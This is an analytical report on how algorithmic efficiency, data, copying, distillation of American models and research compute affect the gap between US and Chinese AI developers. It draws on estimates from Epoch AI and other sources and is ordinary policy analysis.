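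Switching from LSTMs to Transformers saved more compute at larger scales. To reach an easy loss target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer, and for a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they treat as typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain in compute efficiency of 3,360x since the LSTM. Moving to early Transformers accounts for 352x, and adopting Hoffmann and colleagues' balance of parameters and training text accounts for a further factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might have been only about 20x.

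On this account, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was a few inventions whose benefits grew with the size of training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers from this that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller without growth in compute. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it is always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so its annual progress relative to them is zero.

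A shared method can therefore increase the leading country's advantage without changing the compute ratio. Suppose one country's largest run uses ten times the compute of the other's, and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The ratio is still ten, but performance now rises faster with compute, so the gap in loss widens. A government that limits a rival's compute would then also limit how much the rival gains from published ideas.

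The evidence is suggestive at best. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves by another five powers of ten. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve. Developers in both countries also adopted the Transformer years ago, and Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in slope among the later improvements they tested. In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, capability rose less with compute for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 2. It should have risen more if returns to scale were improving, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why it didn't.

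### Does scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Many people think that export controls have forced Chinese developers to become more efficient. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) said that American developers also work on efficiency, but that it is much more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity". His examples were mixture-of-experts models, a DeepSeek attention method that uses only some of the earlier tokens, a Moonshot attention method that needs less compute for long passages, and 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI adds that a developer short of compute may try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. A developer with an enormous run has more to lose if an experiment fails.

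K3 revived the argument. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to...* quotes Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, who pointed out that Moonshot had built its Mooncake software because it lacked chips. She thinks a small laboratory with good judgement can train a frontier model with less compute, though it may lack the money to run the model for customers. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, agreed that Moonshot's talent and research made up for much of the shortage. Speaking before the American rule on remote access, he also noted that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, so the shortage may have been less severe than it looked.

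Most of these examples are ways to run a model more efficiently. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs for earlier tokens, which matters most when it serves many users with long conversations. 4-bit numbers also help mainly with running models, and Moonshot designed Mooncake for serving them, although The Decoder describes it as training software. Such work helps a company with few chips and frees some of them for training, but it hardly raises A. The mixture-of-experts design reduces training compute, but by much less than the 18-fold difference between DeepSeek-V3's total and active parameters, because a much smaller dense model could match its performance. Gundlach and colleagues, drawing on other research, estimate the saving at about 2x. American developers can also use the design.

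Moonshot AI gives the most specific figure, claiming that changes to K3's architecture, training and data together improved "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5x compared with K2. If that is right, K3 had about 17 times K2's effective compute, since its estimated training compute was almost seven times as large. But K2 came out in July 2025, a year before K3, and a 2.5x improvement in a year is slightly below the lowest of the central estimates for the whole field. By this figure, Moonshot kept up or nearly kept up with general progress, and there is no reason to think that it moved ahead of American developers.

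Developers with more compute are also likely to have better algorithms, partly because they can test ideas at a scale where the results are informative. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. If some methods work only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a developer with few chips could discard one of them after a disappointing small test. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, developed the Transformer, modern scaling laws and the first reasoning models.

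Companies with more compute can also pay more for researchers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. It thinks companies with more compute are more likely than those with less to find improvements quickly.

Mertens and colleagues' rough estimates of developers' efficiency vary widely within both China and the United States and show no general Chinese advantage. Scarcity of compute has probably made some Chinese developers more efficient than they would otherwise have been, but this doesn't mean they are more efficient than their American rivals.

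An American run can also look inefficient because its developer had compute to spare. xAI may have found it quicker to use more chips for Grok 4 than to spend months improving its training methods. If so, xAI could close some of the large efficiency gap between K3 and Grok 4 by copying methods that Chinese developers have published. Comparing K3 with the most efficient American models would be fairer, but their developers don't publish how much compute they used.

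### Better data

Data may account for more of the growth in A than algorithms do. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Patel and Han combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained small models on each combination, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes cut it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year.

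The improvement came mostly from selection. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection draws on a copy of much of the web, filtered by a classifier, a small model trained to pick out pages likely to improve a language model. Selection may matter less at the frontier, because large models can absorb more poor text than small ones, and very strict selection would leave so little text that the developer would have to repeat it many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, though its creators claimed 10x for their own new collection.

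Besides selecting existing data, developers now use models to write synthetic data, such as textbook-style explanations or worked solutions, and build training environments for reinforcement learning. An environment consists of tasks and a way to score attempts at them, such as faulty software and tests that pass once the model has repaired it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. It also suggests that better data is the more plausible explanation for why capability improved in a recent year when training compute grew little. Patel and Han tested neither synthetic data nor environments, so their 12x figure doesn't measure the effect of the methods that frontier developers now rely on most.

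Studies usually count all this as algorithmic progress because of how they define it. Ho and colleagues measured how much less text a newer model needed to reach a given performance. Better algorithms and better text both reduce that amount, and the method can't separate their effects. Synthetic data adds a further distortion. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the final model, not the compute another model used to write the data, so the omitted compute appears as an improvement in efficiency.

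Improvements in algorithms and data are also hard to separate in practice. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, attributes the success of reinforcement learning partly to better data. A model can learn from scored attempts only if some succeed, and earlier training on better text made models good enough for that. Millidge does see more genuine algorithmic change recently, such as DeepSeek's attention method.

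The source of an improvement affects how easily it spreads between countries. A developer can describe a new network design in a few pages, and anyone with the released weights can study it. A data set is easier to keep secret, because the weights don't reveal which text the developer selected or which tasks it paid experts to write. If progress now comes mainly from private data, less of it will be shared, and A will differ more between developers. Public collections, however, spread freely. For example, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest made the 2025 collection in Patel and Han's experiment from one published by the American company Hugging Face.

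There is little evidence about which country has the better private data. Large American developers have more money to pay for expert work and environments, but comparable spending figures for Chinese developers don't seem to be public. Moonshot's 51.2 million sandboxes suggest that at least one Chinese developer builds training tasks on a large scale, but the count doesn't measure the quality of those tasks. Moonshot doesn't say how much of K3's 2.5x gain came from data. So although an analyst can reasonably estimate the compute ratio between two countries' largest runs, they have no good basis for assuming that the countries are equal, or that one leads, in the part of A that depends on private data.

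## How far can copying from leading developers replace compute?

Private data are hard to steal, but a competitor can often find out how a leading developer trained its model, or question the finished model and train its own on the answers. The second method is called distillation, and it passes on some of what the stronger model learned. Both methods let a developer reach a given capability with less compute of its own. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling on a large scale. Distillation on that scale could partly explain how models trained with much less compute have stayed close to the frontier.

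### Copying a method

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and published little about how it worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In an essay on developers with little compute, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho compares this with a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1.

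This tenfold difference is a poor measure of how much compute DeepSeek saved by copying the idea. Ho assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, an earlier model, and used relatively little compute for post-training, so the figure for o1 is roughly a figure for GPT-4o. Most of R1's total likewise comes from pre-training DeepSeek-V3. The comparison is therefore mainly between two ordinary language models, GPT-4o and V3, which came out seven months apart, with V3 the later one. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, seven months of general progress would explain a factor of 1.9.

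DeepSeek did benefit from knowing that the approach worked, which let it spend less on ideas that might fail. Ho's other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had released little information. Developers also copy decisions about what to build. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

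Ho doubts that copied methods could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would have advanced by then. Copying hasn't replaced research, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. American developers can also copy Chinese methods, especially from models with released weights.

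Unlike leaders, followers can wait for prices to fall. According to ChinaTalk, leading developers pay a premium for the newest data sets and training environments, which sellers often offer more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. A follower that buys the same environments at a tenth of the price can spend the savings on chips. It also saves research effort, but it still has to use its own compute to train on the material.

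### Training on a stronger model's answers

The name "distillation" comes from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, which Toner (2026) cites in testimony to the US Senate. In the original method, a small "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to possible next tokens. An outsider who uses a commercial model usually sees only the text it produces, but can still collect questions and answers and train the student to predict the answers, as it would any other text. Ho considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for this, but most people in the dispute use it.

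A leading model's answers are valuable because learning to produce them takes a lot of compute. In reinforcement learning, a model also uses compute on failed attempts, while a student model can learn directly from a teacher's successful solution. According to an article in the Hindustan Times, American developers now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. As they use more compute this way, a competitor can save more by training on the results.

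DeepSeek used R1 to teach several smaller models, which it built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and on GPQA, the set of hard science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
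| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student has about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters. Judged by MATH, it kept most of R1's ability, but it scored only 33.8 per cent on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score about 25 per cent. The largest student uses almost as many parameters per token as R1 but scored more than nine points lower on GPQA.

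Ho's estimates of the compute saved differ just as much between tests. Distilling R1 reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. A likely reason is that a few techniques solve many mathematics problems, so a student model can learn them from a modest number of worked examples. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Science questions also require many separate facts, which a student model must have seen in pre-training and be large enough to store. Ho notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which he treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on tests that depend on recalling knowledge.

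### How much it saves across many skills

There is less evidence about broad ability, and it suggests smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other methods, so Ho treats the factor of six as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the originals, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Ho admits this comparison is a bit optimistic because the mini models do much worse on some other tests. The Olmo example measures a saving in training text and the OpenAI example a saving in parameters, and it isn't clear how either translates into compute.

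Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a compute gap several-fold but does not close a tenfold one. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had two-fifths. Ho expects a smaller gain from copying the leader's methods.

Other writers also expect the benefit to vary. Nathan Lambert calls the benefits "very jagged" in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. A developer that lacks the means to train a particular skill can gain a lot from a leading model's answers, but most distillation uses a model to clean and refine existing data. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, which argues for government action, acknowledges that a teacher's answers can interact unpredictably with the student model's earlier training and don't always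 improve the student. Lambert also points out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many settings. A developer that distils must therefore still build training environments and pay for the compute to use them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says that the result of distillation depends partly on how many answers a developer can obtain and partly on the compute it has to train the student model. So distillation and compute are partly complements, because a company with very few chips couldn't make much use of even an enormous collection of answers.

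### Allegations and denials

Wildeford reports in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said in January 2025 there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission. Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, including some 13 million to MiniMax.

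In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, many more than it had reported in February. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million of these to Alibaba, which concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. The increase could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

The US government has adopted the companies' view. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised to share information with American developers about industrial-scale foreign distillation and to help them coordinate their defences (Security Management). He also conceded that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Daily AI Bites, 2026), though they could appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This fits the R1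 results, where the student models came closest to their teacher on a narrow test. Uren (2026), writing in a cybersecurity newsletter, doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese developers much.

Leading Chinese developers deny the accusation, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), and Chinese critics question the motives behind it. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, although they had founded the forum for safety research and its published agenda did not include detecting distillation. According to the Hindustan Times, few Chinese researchers think training on American models is ethically wrong, because American developers built their own models on text taken from the internet without paying.

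Outsiders can't easily check the message counts, since only Anthropic has the full records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it argues in its own policy paper that stopping distillation and chip smuggling could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Some evidence from outside the company also suggests distillation, since Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. But a model could also pick up such phrases from the many chatbot answers people have posted online.

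Even an accurate count of messages wouldn't show how much they improved a model. It would be better evidence that developers expect a benefit than of how large the benefit is. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models.

In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to distil other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would let ByteDance keep narrowing the gap but would make it difficult to overtake the leaders. He acknowledged that the company was falling behind as a result of the ban. If even a company with ByteDance's large revenues loses ground without distillation, then distillation probably matters. However, Zhang's remark can't show how much of any delay the ban caused, and The Information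 reported a different reason for the ban, to avoid angering the White House.

Smaller companies may find it harder to stop distilling. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are all independent and struggle to obtain good data. On this view, they distil mainly to fill gaps in their data, so more chips alone wouldn't remove their reason for doing so.

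### A 13-month lead, halved

The best-known estimate of what distillation is worth to China comes from the Institute for Progress. The think tank favours action against the practice, and Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that several federal agencies and Congress help companies counter it. ChinaTalk describes how the estimate works:

1. The top American developers have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese developers, including the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad.
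2. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Evidence such as the distillation of R1 suggests that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

The remaining 6.5 months are close to the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI has measured. Halving the lead is equivalent to multiplying Chinese compute by four, if each further month of lead requires the same percentage increase in compute. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes this comparison, and a factor of four fits Ho's estimate of "several-fold". But Ho relied partly on the same R1 experiments, so the two estimates aren't independent.

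The ratio of 16 compares all the compute that developers can use, including what they need for research and for serving customers. The ratio between the largest single runs, Grok 4 and Kimi K3, is about 25. 80,000 Hours presents the 16 as a national ratio, although it doesn't compare whole countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one.

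How the estimate converts compute into time also matters. If a factor of 16 is worth 13 months, the quantity that drives capability must grow by

16^(12/13) ≈ 13 times a year

Training compute for the largest runs has grown only about 5x a year, and at that rate a factor of 16 would be worth almost 21 months. The 13-month figure uses a higher rate, close to the growth of *effective* compute, which is 15x a year if runs grow 5x and algorithmic efficiency 3x. That rate makes sense only if Chinese developers already have the Americans' current methods and lack only their compute. If they had to discover those methods themselves, they would be more than 13 months behind. So the figure probably applies if Chinese developers can still copy published methods but can't distil.

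The result is sensitive to the compute ratio. With a ratio of nine instead of 16 and the same conversion from compute to months, the expected lead would be about ten months. An actual lag of seven months would then leave only three for distillation to explain, equivalent to roughly doubling Chinese compute. Other factors, such as cheaper data or more efficient Chinese methods, could also explain those three months.

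The effect of copying is also uncertain because release dates may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk thinks the true lead is about two months longer than those dates suggest, because OpenAI and Anthropic often withhold their best models for months. If the true lag is nine months and compute alone implies 13, all forms of copying together have recovered only four. But ChinaTalk suspects that they are worth more than the Institute's 6.5 months, since distillation is only one of them. A nine-month lag is consistent with that only if compute alone implies a lead of more than 15 months.

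The experiments with R1 are also an imperfect guide to distilling Claude. DeepSeek owned the teacher and could train the students on its complete reasoning, while Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. The students were small and did best in mathematics, whereas a company like Moonshot wants a large model with many skills. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reaches a similar conclusion to the Institute's. The Hindustan Times puts the gap at three to six months and quotes his estimate that it could almost double without distillation. Distillation has probably shortened the Chinese lag by some months, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "half".

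### What else went into Kimi K3

K3's release intensified the debate because its developer, Moonshot, was one of the companies Anthropic had accused. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* takes K3 as a sign that China is using every available means to stay only six to eight months behind, and is becoming more reliant on American technology in the process. CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* attributes K3 and R1 to some mix of distillation, new network design and engineering skill, and says their success shows how talented Chinese researchers are. Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress before K3's release, published as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, similarly said that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese developers' progress.

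A rough calculation supports Chan and CEPA. Ho thinks that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 for each of its 13 million exchanges. In Anthropic's September figures, the companies other than Alibaba account for about 30 million messages in total. If all of these had gone to Moonshot before it finished K3, and each had contained 7,700 tokens, Moonshot would have had about 230 billion tokens. That is about 1 per cent of 20 trillion, a reasonable low estimate for K3's pre-training. Moonshot may also have used other companies' models, or used Claude without Anthropic noticing, but the total would have to be many times larger to supply most of the training text.

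Moonshot must therefore have got most of K3's general knowledge of language and the world from other text, using its own or rented chips. It also designed its own network and built millions of sandboxes, many of them presumably for reinforcement learning. A company that relied only on copied answers would have had little use for the sandboxes.

A small share of the tokens could still have had a large effect on test scores. Lambert thinks that 100 billion tokens from Claude could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, which strongly affects how well the model writes software or carries out long tasks. The alleged campaigns concentrated on these skills. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied most, and come closest to American ones, in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software on its own. K3's lead on a coding leaderboard is therefore weaker evidence of Moonshot's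 independent ability than an equally good result on knowledge or unfamiliar tasks would be. Measuring the effect properly would require retraining K3 without the distilled data, which only Moonshot could do.

### The leader's compute in the follower's model

Distillation hardly appears in a count of training compute. If Moonshot had trained K3 on 100 billion tokens from Claude, the formula would give

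6 × 104.2 billion × 100 billion ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

which is 0.3 per cent of K3's estimated pre-training. CNAS (2026) points out that the teacher's answers come from American infrastructure, which spares Chinese developers' own chips. This saving is small as well. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to write the same number of tokens, at two operations per parameter for each. The follower benefits mainly from the much larger amount of compute that the leader spent earlier, on training the teacher to give good answers.

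Part of a follower's capability can therefore come from a leader's larger training run. Analysts can better account for this by treating distillation as an increase in the follower's algorithmic efficiency than by adding the teacher model's training compute to the student's, because the student acquires only part of the teacher's capability and many students can learn from the same teacher. If distillation multiplies efficiency by four, K3's 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have the effect of 8 × 10^25, and the ratio between Grok 4's run and K3's would fall from about 25 to about 6. The factor could be much larger on a narrow test, so the correction depends on what the analyst is comparing.

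tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation and purchased training environments. For an analyst who uses training compute as an indicator, these American contributions differ in an important way. An operation on a smuggled or rented chip counts towards the size of the run like any other, while the benefit of distillation appears only as a better score than the run's size would lead one to expect.

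The benefit also depends on access that the leader can withdraw. Anthropic says its new defences have so far reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. OpenAI reports that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. A developer can also delay the release of its best model, which prevents outsiders from distilling it until then. If such measures last, Chinese developers will need more compute of their own to stay as close as they are now, and a relationship between compute and capability fitted to their past models will overestimate the capability of their next ones.

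Ahmed reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. If they do, it will be hard to identify the cause, because the US government restricted rented chips only a few months after American developers strengthened their defences. An analyst could learn more by comparing individual companies. If ByteDance, which has given up distilling other companies' models, kept pace with Chinese rivals that had relied on distillation, that would suggest the practice had helped less than the Institute for Progress estimated.

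## What does the size of the final run leave out?

The final training run produces the released model. Before it, developers run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. This research takes far more compute than the final run at the three companies for which there are figures. A developer that copies others saves mostly on this research. After the final run, developers need chips to run the model for customers and their own staff.

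### Research before the final run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on inference. The final training runs of the resulting models cost about $480 million, or 7 per cent of the combined $6.8 billion.

The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to interpret an entry of $1 billion for research compute, which OpenAI had spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over four years, that spending would be $4 billion, and final runs would make up about 7 per cent of research and development compute instead of 9.6 per cent.

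Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with the cost of the companies' final runs. Denain and Wu converted each model's training compute into chip-hours, assuming 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for most of the training, and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3. Developers pay for research before they release a model, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

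| Developer | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

On these figures, OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on research and development. Z.ai spent about 50% more than MiniMax on research and development but slightly less on final runs, so ranking the two by their final runs would put them in the wrong order.

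The differences between the companies could easily be noise. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, although that figure is too low because the research spending still includes work on them. The spending figure for Z.ai covers only computing bought from other companies, so its true share is probably somewhat below 12.3 per cent. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can skip experiments that the leaders have already done, but of the two, only MiniMax fits this expectation.

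Three companies are also too few to establish a national pattern, especially as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance are not among them. The shares measure spending rather than operations, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Still, the shares would have to be very wrong for the final run to be the main use of research compute at any of the three companies.

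### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's cost estimate for GPT-4.5 assumes that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35 per cent utilisation, that implies 1.1 × 10^26 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP, with 2.3 × 10^26 at the logarithmic midpoints of the two ranges. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 4 × 10^27, which looks much too high because 100,000 H100s would need more than three and a half years to reach it.

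OpenAI released GPT-5 six months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the midpoint for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better at many useful tasks, such as programming and search. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern.

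Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models then made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, the developer might spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training. The saving varies a lot between benchmarks, and the estimate is based on limited data.

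OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training a larger model takes more compute for each attempt and experiment, and OpenAI would have needed more training tasks than it probably had. It was also under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models were better at programming. According to Epoch AI's Josh You, quoted in Transformer, OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. A smaller GPT-5 was also cheaper to run for customers.

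Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship model would take more compute to train than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run. An analyst who had read GPT-5's smaller run as a sign of American decline would have been wrong about both GPT-5's capability and what OpenAI would do next.

Astra nevertheless probably took up a smaller share of OpenAI's chips than GPT-4.5 did. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and nearly 400,000 a year later, so it may have had around 200,000 when it trained GPT-4.5 in mid-2024. A run on 63,000 H100s, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range, would have used about a third of them. Astra's 100,000 or so Blackwell chips equal about 250,000 H100s. OpenAI hasn't said when it trained Astra, but that is 14 per cent of the 1.74 million H100e it had at the end of 2025, and about 7 per cent of what it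 would have had by mid-2026 if its computing power kept growing 4x a year.

### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning started from such a small base that it could grow many times over with little effect on total training compute. If post-training takes a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9 per cent, while increasing it a hundredfold roughly doubles the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. From that starting point, it would catch up with pre-training in eight months, and after that it could not keep growing so much faster than the developer's whole budget.

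American developers use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, according to an article in The Economist that the Hindustan Times republished. The article doesn't name a source for this figure.

Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a company that helps developers train their models, told Kantrowitz (2026) that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, and that the share had probably been smaller before. This describes one supplier's work, so it can't confirm a figure about developers' compute. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute the major recent gains in capability to more compute for reinforcement learning. It is therefore fairly clear that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of developers' training compute, but not how large that share is.

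The Economist's figure is hard to believe as a share of *all* compute. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that split still holds, reinforcement learning would have to use all the rest, leaving none for pre-training. The figure is more plausible as a share of training compute.

The figure also depends on whether it measures chip time or operations. Chips run at lower utilisation when they generate text than when they process it in pre-training. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text, but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. If a developer divided its chip time equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning would account for about 30 per cent of the operations at the midpoint of the first range and 12 per cent at the midpoint of the second. A method that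 uses half the chip time could therefore add rather little to a count in FLOP.

### Why outsiders can't easily count it

The usual formula for training compute needs only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to write the attempts that the developer scores, which gives

C ≈ 2 × N × G + 6 × N × T

where N is the number of active parameters, G is the number of tokens the model generates, and T is the number of those tokens it then trains on. If the developer trains on every attempt, each token takes 8 operations per parameter. If it keeps only one token in ten, each token it trains on takes 26, because the model had to generate ten tokens to get it. An outsider who knew N and T exactly could therefore still be wrong by a factor of three.

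Outsiders usually don't know G or T. They can't infer these values from the pre-training data or from the size of the released weights, which is the same however many attempts the model made. The estimate for Kimi K3 therefore covers only pre-training.

The hardware method is also harder to apply, because the plausible range for utilisation is wide and the work need not happen in one place. Attempts are separate from one another, so a developer can generate them in several data centres and send the results to the cluster that adjusts the parameters. The developer can also use chips that are too slow for a large pre-training run. China's H20s suit this work well because they have fast memory. An observer who watched only for a large training cluster could miss much of this work.

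### More computing for each answer

A developer can also improve a model's answers without further training by letting it reason for longer. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of the model's scores on AIME, the set of mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's summary of an analysis by Toby Ord, using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score from about 20 to about 80 per cent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, compute for reinforcement learning would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from inference. Epoch AI thinks the returns to reinforcement learning may be higher than this, and one mathematics test is a narrow basis for a general rule.

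Inference compute can also substitute, roughly, for training compute as a whole. *How Well Does RL Scale?* cites estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute gives about the same improvement as a hundredfold increase in training compute. If the same relationship holds for smaller differences, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader by using about 32 times as much compute for each answer. That might be worthwhile for a mathematics competition or an important research problem, but it would be far too expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

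Serving users already takes a large share of the chips, though the share differs between companies and from year to year. At OpenAI, inference rose from about a quarter of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. At Anthropic it fell. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives these figures from the company's filing for its share sale, partly with estimates of its own:

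| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
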